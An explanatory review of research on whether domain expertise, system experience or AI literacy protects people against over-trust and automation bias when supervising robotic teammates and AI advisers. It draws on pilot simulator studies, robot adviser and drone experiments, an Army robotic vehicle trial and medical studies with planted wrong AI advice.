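# Does expertise protect against over-trust in robotic teammates? The evidence, and its use in training leaders

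## What over-trust is, and why expertise might or might not prevent it

Over-trust in automation is the belief that a machine is more capable than it is. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have examined it for decades, first among pilots and plant operators and more recently among people who take advice from artificial intelligence. It is also a concern with robotic teammates, which are robots or software agents that have their own role in a team and that people must coordinate with as well as operate. One example would be a ground robot that goes ahead of a patrol and marks buildings as clear.

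A commander or manager who adds a robot to a team has to decide who will monitor it. The obvious choice is the most experienced person available, who may know the job well enough to notice the robot's mistakes. But experts may miss mistakes they could have recognised because they aren't watching at the time, or they may reject a good deal of the robot's sound advice along with the bad.

### Trust, reliance and the errors people make

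Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, what the person does with the machine. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Operators may also use a controller they think poorly of. According to *Understanding Is Key*, a study of trust in a real-world automation system, operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant did this when faults made the plant too hard to run by hand.

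A questionnaire can measure over-trust, but over-reliance, which means acting on a system's output when it is wrong, can be measured only by observing what people do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews recent experiments and argues that trust scores are a poor guide to whether people use AI advice well. In an extreme example from *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026), the simulated teams with an unreliable robot ended up with the highest trust of any scenario and the lowest task success, 33.4%. Those teams were software agents following rules that Kalluri wrote, so the result shows only that high trust can accompany poor performance in a model.

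Relying on a machine too little is also an error. Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 paper that gave the field much of its vocabulary, call over-reliance "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". They trace disuse mostly to false alarms, which lead people to ignore a system even when it is right. More recent terms for rejecting a system's correct output are "under-reliance" and "algorithm aversion".

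Over-reliance comes in two forms. A commission error is following wrong advice, as when a squad walks into a building that the robot wrongly marked as clear. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the robot rolls past a tripwire without a warning and nobody checks for tripwires. Omissions are probably harder to catch, since there is no recommendation to examine. Lee and See cite an experiment by Meyer in which people were more cautious with automation that signaled a problem than with automation whose ordinary signal meant that all was well.

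Most work in this area aims for calibration. Trust is calibrated when it matches the machine's real capabilities, and reliance is calibrated when a person accepts correct advice and rejects wrong advice. Lee and See add two properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how closely differences in trust follow differences in capability. Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to particular functions and moments, so that someone might trust a robot's map in daylight but doubt the same map in smoke. Both matter for expertise because an expert could avoid over-trust by trusting the robot less only where it is less capable, even if their overall trust is as high as a novice's.

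### Three things called expertise

"Experienced" can mean at least three things here. Domain expertise is skill at the task itself, such as reading mammograms or identifying aircraft. System experience is time spent working with one particular automated system. AI literacy is general knowledge of how AI systems work and fail. A person can have one of these without the others. For example, a sergeant who has cleared buildings for fifteen years may be using a particular robot for the first time, a contractor who has driven that model for two years may never have cleared a building, and a computer science graduate may know why image classifiers fail in fog but be unable to do either job.

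Studies often vary two of these at once, which makes their results easy to misread. In an experiment by Riley that Lee and See describe, pilots trusted automation more than students did and handed more of the work to it. The experiment used an artificial laboratory task with no direct connection to a real system, so flying skill was of little use. Lee and See attribute the difference to the pilots' long familiarity with automation, so the result should not be read as a finding about skilled professionals in general.

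Believing oneself to be an expert is different from all of these. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) summarise earlier research as showing that experts tend to discount even superior advice while novices tend to follow even poor advice, mainly because of how capable they feel. Their own experiment, on personal finance decisions, therefore measured perceived expertise rather than credentials. If they are right about the cause, a confident amateur and an experienced professional may treat a machine's advice in much the same way, with very different results.

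Differences between people may also matter less than differences between machines. Kalluri reproduces figures from a meta-analysis of human-robot studies by Hancock and colleagues, in which a robot's performance correlated with trust at 0.60 and the human's ability at 0.27. Kalluri gives two conflicting counts of the studies behind these figures, so they should be treated as rough. They also concern trust as an attitude, so they don't show who catches errors.

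### Why an expert might catch the mistake

The simplest argument for having an expert supervise the machine is that an expert can work out the answer independently. For example, someone who can read a scan can compare their own reading with the machine's, which a person without that skill can't do.

Much of what looks like resistance to bad advice may just be knowing the answer. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed five public experiments on AI advice, and one of them, a trip-planning study with 258 participants, supports this idea. Average accuracy after wrong advice ranged from 21% to 72% across six versions of the task, but most of that spread was there before participants saw the advice. They did badly with wrong advice on the versions where they did badly alone, and the advice lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points on average.

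That protection is limited by what the expert knows, and the cases a machine gets wrong may be hard for people too. In a dermatology study that Liu also reanalysed, participants had an average of 15.5 years of experience. On the five cases where the AI gave wrong advice, they were right only 51% of the time before seeing the advice and 44% afterwards. In a companion study on judging art, non-experts' accuracy on the wrong-advice cases fell from 51% to 34%. The smaller drop among the dermatologists is what one would expect if expertise protects against over-trust, but the comparison is weak evidence because the studies also used different tasks.

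Self-confidence is another reason expertise might prevent over-trust. Lee and Moray, whose experiments Lee and See review, found that people's choice between manual and automatic control depends on how their trust in the machine compares with their confidence in themselves. Operators tend to keep control when self-confidence is high and trust is low, and lean towards the automatic controller when self-confidence is low. Experts usually have more confidence in their own work, so they should be less likely to hand over control.

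Being able to check an answer and being confident in one's own ability could both protect against over-trust, but they lead to different predictions. The ability to check should help a person reject wrong advice in particular, while confidence should make a person reject more advice of every kind. Confidence can also be misplaced. Lee and See describe a study in which people trusted their own ability over an automated aid, even though the aid's performance was modelled on their own behaviour and was exactly as good. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju with 249 people, in which those who overestimated their competence tended to reject advice they should have taken.

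A more accurate sense of their own ability did not help people spot bad recommendations in that experiment, though it may still be worth having. The experiment included a tutorial designed to correct people's self-assessments, and Liu reanalyzed the data. Among participants who had misjudged their own performance, the tutorial cut the average error in self-assessment from 1.67 to 1.14, but accuracy on the cases with wrong advice hardly changed.

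### Why an expert might stop looking

Checking a machine takes effort, which seems wasted when the machine is reliable. Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. Automation bias means relying on a system's output instead of checking for oneself. Researchers mostly treated the two as separate problems until Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explained both in terms of attention.

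Their account starts with workload. A person has several tasks at once, some done by hand and one handled by a machine, and these compete for attention. The manual tasks go wrong immediately if neglected, whereas the automated task usually goes fine, so the person gradually gives more attention to the manual work.

The drift is hard to reverse because the machine is usually right, so skipping a check rarely does visible harm. Lee and See describe the resulting loop, in which people monitor a highly trusted system less often, so they can miss its occasional faults and may come to trust it even more. If the machine then fails to report a problem, a person who has stopped looking makes an omission error. If it recommends the wrong action, a person who has stopped comparing its output with the raw evidence makes a commission error. On this account, complacency and automation bias are overlapping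 results of the same loss of attention, and the size of that loss depends on the person, the situation and the machine together.

The best evidence for the role of attention is Lee and See's report that people whose only job was to monitor the automation detected almost all of its failures, while people who also had other tasks missed many. The multi-task experiment gave the same pattern when repeated with highly experienced pilots and with rarer faults. If ignorance caused the misses, the pilots should have done better.

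Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also conclude that automation bias affects both groups and occurs in teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. Experiments that expose trainees to a system's failures test this last claim. On Parasuraman and Manzey's account, expertise does not protect people because an expert who has stopped looking at the evidence cannot use their skill at judging it. The most experienced person on a team may also have the most other work to do, which on this theory would make them the worst person to supervise a robot.

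A short run of good advice can be enough to form a habit of accepting it. In one of the experiments Liu reanalysed, chess players received AI advice whose quality fell from 80% to 20% after the twentieth of thirty trials. The share of good final moves dropped from 70% just before the change to 21% just after it, and recovered only to 33% by the end. The players' own first choices, made before they saw the advice, showed no comparable drop, but they kept taking the advice after it had become poor.

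One objection is that checking less often can be sensible. If a machine rarely errs and each check takes time from something else, the best policy is to check seldom and accept that a few errors will get through. Lee and See discuss this view, which they attribute to Moray. For this reason, the usual definition of complacency, as *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* gives it, requires both monitoring below some normative rate and a resulting failure, so a missed fault alone does not prove complacency. This distinction matters less to a commander than to a theorist, since the error gets through either way.

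Long use does not always push people towards over-reliance. Kalluri cites work in which operators with extensive robot experience reacted less to any single success or failure and matched their trust to the robot's reliability more accurately over time. Wolczynski and colleagues found that people who rated themselves as experts accepted less and less advice as a session went on, although all the advice was appropriate. They attribute the decline to the burden of repeatedly weighing a recommendation against one's own judgement. The weary expert who stops considering the machine's advice is saving effort, as is the complacent operator who stops checking the machine.

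### A worked example

Suppose a task has two possible answers, such as "hostile" and "not hostile", and a robot recommends one of them. Since there are only two, a person who rejects wrong advice ends up with the right answer, and a person who rejects right advice ends up with the wrong one. If the robot is right with probability *r*, then

team accuracy = *r* × (share of right advice accepted) + (1 − *r*) × (share of wrong advice rejected).

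Suppose a novice accepts 95% of a robot's right advice and rejects 20% of its wrong advice, while an expert accepts 80% of the right advice and rejects 60% of the wrong advice. The expert rejects three times as much wrong advice, which is the measure most people have in mind when they worry about over-trust. But if the robot is right 90% of the time, the novice's team scores 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20, or 87.5%, and the expert's scores 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.60, or 78%.

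| Robot is right | Robot alone | With the novice | With the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 72% |
| 73% | 73% | about 75% | about 75% |
| 90% | 90% | 87.5% | 78% |

The expert and the novice supervise equally well when the robot is right about 73% of the time. The expert does better below that accuracy and the novice does better above it, because a good robot gives a lot of right advice that a supervisor can mistakenly reject and very little wrong advice to catch. At 90%, both do worse than the robot would alone.

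It helps to ask where the expert's figures could come from. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a fuller formula, which separates the cases where person and machine already agree from those where one of them is wrong. If *p* is the person's accuracy when working alone, *H* the share of right advice the person takes after starting out wrong, and *F* the share of wrong advice the person takes after starting out right, then

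team accuracy = *p* × *r* + *p* × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *F*) + (1 − *p*) × *r* × *H*.

An expert who is right 75% of the time when working alone, and who yields to the robot in one disagreement out of five whether the robot is right or wrong, would accept 80% of right advice and reject 60% of wrong advice, exactly the figures above. This expert cannot tell good advice from bad in a dispute, so what looks like vigilance comes entirely from knowing the job.

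Under the same assumptions, if the expert and the robot make their errors independently, the 90% robot is right in three out of four disagreements, so the expert should usually give way. The 60% robot is right in only one out of three, so the expert should usually hold firm. The expert would do better to ignore that robot altogether, scoring 75% alone against 72% with its help. *Beyond AI advice* reaches the same result in general terms: a readiness to accept advice improves performance when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt it when the person is more accurate. Independence is a generous assumption, however. If the robot tends to fail on cases that are also hard for people, the expert will catch fewer of its errors than this arithmetic implies.

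The comparison so far treats all mistakes as equally bad, but in many jobs some are worse than others. Suppose that following wrong advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice, as it might if the advice were to open fire. The expert is then the better supervisor until the robot is right about 96% of the time. Which of the two people to choose therefore depends on how reliable the robot is and how much harm each kind of error does.

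### Measuring both errors

Real people show the same trade-off as the invented ones. In the art study, Liu found that participants who were more accurate when the AI was wrong tended to be less accurate when it was right, with a correlation of −0.42. The association was weaker among the dermatologists. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), skilled quiz players working with an AI missed its help on 3.9% of opportunities and were misled by it on 1.7%. Someone who counted only the cases where the AI misled them would have concluded that the players had little to learn.

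The interface can also affect both rates. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared a plain display of AI advice with one that broke the advice down and explained it. The second display made people more willing to follow the AI but no better at telling when they should. Acceptance of right advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while rejection of wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. Because the AI was right three times in four, the overall rate of appropriate reliance still rose, from 61.8% to 66.9%.

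An evaluation of experts therefore has to report how much right advice they accept, how much wrong advice they reject, how reliable the machine was, and how people performed without it. It also needs enough cases of wrong advice to measure the rejection rate precisely. The art and dermatology studies each included only five per person. For someone whose true rejection rate is 60%, the rate measured from five cases has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, which is far too large to tell a vigilant supervisor from a careless one. Averages over a large group are much more precise, but a commander choosing one person for the job needs an estimate for that individual.

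The studies that measure both errors so far provide little evidence about experts. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, all of which used objective measures of appropriate reliance, and 20 of them tested novices.

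## Experiments with pilots, drone crews and robot advisers

In the 1990s, long before most of the experiments on AI advice, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka worked with NASA's Ames Research Center to test commercial pilots in flight simulators and students on a simplified flying task. Pilots have both domain expertise and system experience, so if either protects against over-reliance, pilots should be hard to mislead.

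### Pilots and a false engine fire

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, whose instruments are electronic displays, fly scenarios in which they could make both omission and commission errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting system announced an engine fire that did not exist. Before the flights, the researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

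The pilots' own questionnaire answers contradict the argument that they were right to shut down the engine because ignoring a real fire is much worse than shutting down a healthy engine. The pilots knew the right rule and had recently heard about the other indicators, so teaching them more about engine fires would probably not have helped.

*Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) reports that pilots in the simulator studies "remembered" seeing several of the other fire indicators, which had not been present, and used them to justify the shutdown. Mosier concludes that experience can work against pilots by creating a "false coherence", in which they see what they expect to see.

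She explains this by the difference between looking out of the window and reading instruments. A pilot looking outside combines many imperfect cues, and practice makes this fast. An experienced pilot may simply see that it is time to descend, while a novice has to calculate. Instrument readings are precise, but the pilot has to check that they agree with each other and with the mode the aircraft is in, and a quick impression is a poor way to do that. On the Airbus A320, for example, "−33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute in one mode and looked very much like the setting for a descent angle of 3.3 degrees in another.

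If Mosier is right, the fast recognition that makes someone good at the job can contribute to the error. This would differ from the loss of attention that Parasuraman and Manzey describe, because a pilot could look at the display and still misread it. But the false memories are weak evidence that experience is the cause, because novices might have misremembered too. A proper test would give the same false warning to pilots with different amounts of experience.

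Pilots do check when they notice a conflict and have time. In a later experiment that Mosier describes, pilots who met contradictory information took longer to reach a diagnosis, looked at more of the evidence and double-checked more of it. Under time pressure, which a fire warning also creates, they searched less thoroughly and made less accurate diagnoses.

*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots. In both groups, people who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, and conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more. A commander therefore can't assume that telling people they are accountable will make them more careful.

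An earlier NASA study suggests that the design of a procedure also matters. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) compared a paper checklist with two electronic ones during a simulated engine shutdown, and working from the list with working from memory. Their results suggest that crews gather less information as the procedure becomes more automatic, whether because the checklist reports the state of the aircraft for them or because they run through the steps from memory. The memory result is relevant to expertise because experienced crews are the most able to work without the list.

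Aviation Today gives figures that seem to come from the same study, though it credits them only to "other researchers". With paper checklists, 25% of pilots shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews who had automatic sensing, and the article presents these shutdowns as errors. If the figures do come from this study, the kind of checklist made a very large difference among trained pilots.

### What the students did

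The students used a much simpler program on a desktop computer. Skitka reports in *Automation* that 80 undergraduates used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

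Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, even though the correct information was on the screen. Only one of them followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all of them.

These students over-relied on the aid even though, on average, they did not over-trust it. They estimated that it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to follow more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. A supervisor who knows a robot's error rate might likewise miss its errors because they feel that the robot is responsible for catching them.

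Students with the aid still did better overall. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for students without it, because the aid was right on the other 88 events. As in the earlier worked example, a team can make many commission errors and still do better than a person alone.

Skitka then tested whether a second person would help. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring, but the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve. The pairs made about as many errors as the individuals. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions.

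Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. The evidence that a second person makes no difference comes from a study of students. NASA ran a companion study with professional pilots, and Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem for them too. But that study included only two-person crews, so it could not measure whether a second pilot helped.

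The same experiment compared three ways of briefing students. Those who learned about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, followed 43% of the aid's wrong instructions, compared with 64% for those given the ordinary briefing. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions did not reliably help, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. None of these measures reduced omission errors.

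The students' 65% and the pilots' near-unanimous engine shutdowns do not show that professionals did worse, because the tasks were too different to compare. The students responded to six wrong instructions on simple gauges, while the pilots had to deal with an apparent emergency on a realistic flight deck. The pilots' result is good evidence that professional skill does not eliminate commission errors. To find out whether skill reduces them, researchers would need to have novices and pilots face the same event.

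### Robot advisers and people new to the task

A robotic teammate may be harder to ignore than a cockpit message because it can talk and respond to disagreement. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tested this with a simulated drone mission in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw eight aerial photographs in quick succession, each with a symbol marking the site as enemy or civilian. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.

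After the participant answered, a robot that had introduced itself as fallible agreed or disagreed at random. The participant could then change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. Participants did not learn during the task whether their answers were correct, so they had no direct way to discover how poor the advice was.

| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
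| Participants | 135 undergraduates | 423 US adults |
| First answers correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Correct over all trials (estimate) | about 63% | about 53% |

UC Merced's press release, *Study* (2024), summarises this as a fall from about 70% to about 50%. That drop applies only to the half of trials on which the robot disagreed. When it agreed, people almost always kept their answer. If their first answers were equally accurate on both kinds of trial, overall accuracy fell by roughly half as much, as the last row of the table shows. That is still a large loss of accuracy from advice that contained no information.

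In the experiments, participants' behaviour and beliefs both pointed to over-trust. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 on average and their own 2.85, although only the robot was guessing. Those who considered the robot more intelligent were more likely to defer to it.

Self-confidence seemed to offer some protection, as Lee and Moray's work would predict. In the laboratory, participants who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had rated their confidence beforehand at 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed their answer. People in both experiments were also less likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one, a small sign that knowing the answer helps.

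Neither experiment tested experts, and Holbrook and colleagues call for studies of military, police and emergency medical personnel. But giving soldiers the same task would not tell us much about domain expertise. Participants had to remember arbitrary symbols flashed on a screen for less than a second, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that this does not resemble real military procedures. A drone operator with ten years of experience might be no better at it. Soldiers might still defer less to robots, or more, but a useful test of their skill would need targets they know how to identify.

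Holbrook recommends in the UC Merced release that people apply doubt consistently. This would have worked well in these experiments, where the best policy was to ignore the robot, but it would help a supervisor less if the robot were usually right.

Participants in Holbrook's experiments met the robot only briefly, whereas soldiers may work with one for months. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) studied 62 US military cadets (average age 19) who spent three months with an adviser in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. Both helped with the same jobs, such as gathering intelligence and checking targets.

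At the end, each cadet considered a dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in a war. The cadets chose from five options, received written advice to minimise total deaths, and chose again. About half changed their answer (20 of the 41 with a robot adviser and 10 of the 21 with a human one). The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again. Sixteen of them returned to their original choice.

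The results for the robot and human advisers were similar, but with so few cadets the true difference could be as large as 25 percentage points in either direction. The study also had no group that answered the question again without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds simply because they had longer to think.

The dilemma had no agreed right answer, so these changes are not over-reliance in the usual sense. A cadet who changes position after hearing a new argument may be reasoning well. The robot still influenced cadets after three months of working together, but the study reveals little about the effect of experience with the system, because every cadet had the same amount. A comparison with cadets new to the robot could have shown whether familiarity made its advice more persuasive.

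### Experienced crews and robotic vehicles

*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes a more encouraging result from an experiment with fighter pilots by Lyons and colleagues. The experiment concerned the "pull-down effect", in which one unreliable machine reduces people's trust in the reliable machines around it. This form of under-trust can lead a crew to neglect equipment that works.

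Thirteen experienced pilots, some of them retired, each flew six scenarios in an immersive cockpit simulator. In each scenario they watched four drones for errors, reported unusual behaviour and chose one drone to strike a ground target. In four scenarios one drone made errors, but the pilots' trust in the other drones did not fall significantly.

Lee and See would call this specificity, a quality one hopes for in an expert supervisor. But thirteen people are too few to rule out a modest pull-down effect, and the experiment included no novices. Earlier studies that found the effect used laboratory tasks, so the realistic simulator, rather than the pilots' experience, may explain the different result. Lyons told Dolan that the finding needs replication.

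These pilots seem to have done much better than the ones who shut down an engine, possibly because their task explicitly included watching the drones for errors. They had other work, but they knew what to look for. The drone study also measured something different. Its main result concerns how much the pilots trusted each drone, and a pilot could judge all four sensibly and still follow a bad recommendation in a hurry.

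Watching for errors also added to the pilots' workload, which they reported as higher with the unreliable drone than with the reliable ones. They reported less workload with drones they trusted more. If workload leads people to stop checking, as Parasuraman and Manzey argue, supervising one unreliable drone could leave a pilot with less attention for the others.

In a US Army trial, by contrast, soldiers did not want to use the automation. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial, which involved 12 soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. Eight operated robotic combat vehicles or fired their weapons by remote control, and four crewed the vehicles from which the robots were controlled. They trained in simulation and then on the real vehicles before taking part in live-fire exercises.

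The soldiers reported little trust in the robotic vehicles. On a trustworthiness scale from 1 to 7, operators gave the vehicles an average of 1.57 and gunners gave them 3.50. Both groups were reluctant to use the autonomous functions. Even after substantial training, the soldiers did many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the new technology.

Parasuraman and Riley would call this disuse if the automation could have done those tasks well, but whether it could is unclear. The vehicles were early prototypes with technical faults, and safety rules limited their speed in autonomous mode. Soldiers who had seen the systems break down may have been right to keep control. Brewer and colleagues would have needed a record of when the automation was right and when the soldiers overrode it before they could classify this caution as an error.

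Judging by crew scores, experience may have helped with the job itself. The least experienced of the four crews scored 299 points out of a possible 700, while the others scored 600, 684 and 685. It scored low because it was slow to identify and destroy targets. Over-reliance on the robot is not among the reasons given, and one novice crew would be weak evidence in any case.

The gunners also rated the vehicles' self-driving poorly, even though they had never used it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that they may have picked up this opinion from the operators. If so, one person's experience with a robot can shape how a whole crew treats it. Whether that helps or harms the crew would depend on whether that person is right about the robot.

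Holbrook's participants trusted a robot that was guessing, while these soldiers distrusted vehicles they had trained on for some time. The soldiers' military background might explain the difference, but so might the obvious faults they had seen in the Army's vehicles, since Holbrook's robot spoke fluently and never visibly failed. The two studies differ in too many ways to separate these explanations.

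### Would the same results hold for a robot in the field?

Few robot studies have varied expertise directly. Holbrook's participants were students and members of the public, and the cadets all had the same three months with their adviser. Lyons and colleagues tested only experienced pilots. The Army trial included one crew less experienced than the others, but its design did not separate the effects of job skill from those of practice with the vehicles.

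A better experiment would give the same robot, with the same errors, to four groups: people who know the job, the robot, both or neither. Researchers would then count how often each group followed wrong advice and rejected right advice. This would be expensive with armoured vehicles but much cheaper in a simulator.

Much of the more detailed evidence on expertise comes from people taking advice from a screen, so it matters whether a physical robot changes the result. In Holbrook's laboratory experiment, half of the participants sat with a life-sized humanoid robot and the others saw the same robot projected at the same height. Those with the physical robot rated it slightly more intelligent, but they were no more likely to change their answers or their decisions to fire.

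Both versions looked and spoke like a person, so the experiment did not compare a robot with an ordinary display. The online experiment came closer, because one version of its robot was a box with cameras that gave its advice during the task only as text. When this version disagreed with participants, they reversed 65.1% of their answers, compared with 67.9% for the talking humanoid. The adviser's form seems to matter little when people judge what an image contains.

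Physical presence may matter more when a robot asks a person to do something. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge and others in which a robot asked people to do odd things, such as throw books in the rubbish. People complied more often when the robot was in the room than when it appeared on a screen. *Robots in the moral loop* cites another experiment involving physical action, an evacuation study by Robinette and colleagues (2016), as evidence that artificial agents can influence people. Results from screen experiments are therefore a better guide to how a commander will treat a robot's report that a building is clear than to whether a squad will follow the robot inside.

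## Experiments comparing novices and experts in medicine and office work

Medical studies have given novices and experts the same wrong advice, a comparison missing from the pilot and robot studies. Researchers can confirm a patient's diagnosis with tissue samples or a panel of specialists, then plant wrong advice in chosen cases and see who follows it. Hospitals also employ many people who do the same job with very different amounts of practice.

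*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in which trainee doctors read breast images, counts a response as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. But a trainee might have reached the same wrong answer alone, and the best-known experiment includes no readings without AI that could show whether this happened.

### Mammograms with planted errors

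In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

Eleven of the readers were inexperienced, 11 were moderately experienced and five were very experienced, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the radiological society that published the study. They had spent an average of 5 months, 13 months and almost 11 years reading mammograms, respectively, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. The first two groups had more experience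 than these figures suggest. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) reports that their overall experience averaged 2.8 and 5.4 years.

When the suggestion was right, the groups did about equally well. Inexperienced readers scored 79.7%, moderately experienced readers 81.3% and very experienced readers 82.3%. When it was wrong, they scored 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. That works out to two or three right answers on the 12 planted errors for an inexperienced reader, three for a moderately experienced one, and five or six for a very experienced one.

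The gap between right and wrong suggestions was statistically significant within every group. Dratsch and colleagues also found that inexperienced readers were significantly more likely than either of the other groups to follow suggestions that made an image look more suspicious than it was.

The published standard deviations also allow a rough check on the accuracy figures. The most experienced readers scored about 21 points above the middle group, with a standard error of about 5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with only five readers. The 5-point gap between the lower two groups could easily be chance, which is not surprising because only eight months of mammography separated them.

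These experts were at least as accurate as the other readers when the AI was right, so they did not resist bad advice at the expense of good advice, as the invented expert in the earlier worked example did. On these figures, they would be the better supervisors however reliable the AI was. With an AI that was right on 70% of images, overall accuracy works out at about 62%, 64% and 71%. Only the most experienced readers, at 71%, did as well as they would have by copying every suggestion.

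It is unclear whether the experts resisted the advice or just read the images better, because the researchers did not test the readers without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging notes. Accuracy on the other 28 images can't replace that test, because correct advice from the AI may have raised it.

Self-confidence may also have played a part. The inexperienced readers rated the AI's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10 and their own skill at a median of 2. Given that gap, it was reasonable for them to defer to the AI, particularly after it had been right ten times in a row, but they had no way to tell when it started making mistakes.

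AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a later experiment in which the AI failed to flag cancers, rather than suggesting a wrong category. The median share of cancers that readers caught fell from 71% to 39%, and eye tracking showed that they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account of omission errors.

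### Aneurysms, eardrums, X-rays and autism

Four more recent studies repeat the comparison in other fields, and all of them include some reading without AI.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. Commercial software had raised a false alarm on half of the scans. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025), 259 Swedish doctors and medical students made diagnoses from 21 pictures of eardrums, first without advice and then with invented AI advice that was wrong for three of the pictures.

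In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested students and qualified radiographers, the staff who take X-rays. The study's AI was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians, ten of them still in training, which of eight children they would refer for an autism evaluation. The AI in this study was wrong about two of the children.

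| Study | Participants | Accuracy when the AI was wrong, least to most experienced (without AI in brackets) | Test of the difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 20%, 25%, 46% (not measured) | Significant for suggestions that were too high |
| Kim and colleagues | 9 radiologists | False alarms firmly dismissed: 23% (63%), 47% (60%), 63% (63%) | None, only tests within each group |
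| Hedman and colleagues | 259 doctors and students | 17% (35%), 24% (40%), 27% (42%), 36% (56%) | None for these three images |
| Rainey and colleagues | 54 students, 40 radiographers | 49% (59%), 64% (69%) | Not significant |
| Leroy and colleagues | 21 clinicians | 0 of 4 decisions, 4 of 6 decisions (not comparable) | Significant, but on very few decisions |

The most experienced group did best with wrong advice in every row, but that doesn't mean they resisted it. In the eardrum study, doctors with at least 11 years of practice were right about the three images 56% of the time on their own and 36% of the time after the wrong advice. Their accuracy fell by 20 percentage points, slightly more than the students' 18. They still did better than the students after the advice, mainly because they had been more accurate before it.

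After wrong advice from the AI, the most experienced doctors gave up about 47% of their right answers, compared with 58% for students. Some of those changes would have happened anyway, but probably not many, because when the AI agreed with a right answer, participants changed it only 9% of the time. Hedman and colleagues still conclude that the wrong advice did not mislead the most experienced doctors. They divided the number of right answers people abandoned after wrong advice by the number they kept, and treated only values above 1 as a sign that the AI was misleading people. The ratio was 0.9 for the most experienced doctors and 1.4 for students.

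The experienced doctors also seem to have made better use of good advice. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they corrected themselves about 60% of the time, compared with 48% for students. Hedman and colleagues did not test either difference for significance, but if both are real, practice improved the doctors' judgement of the advice as well as their knowledge of eardrums.

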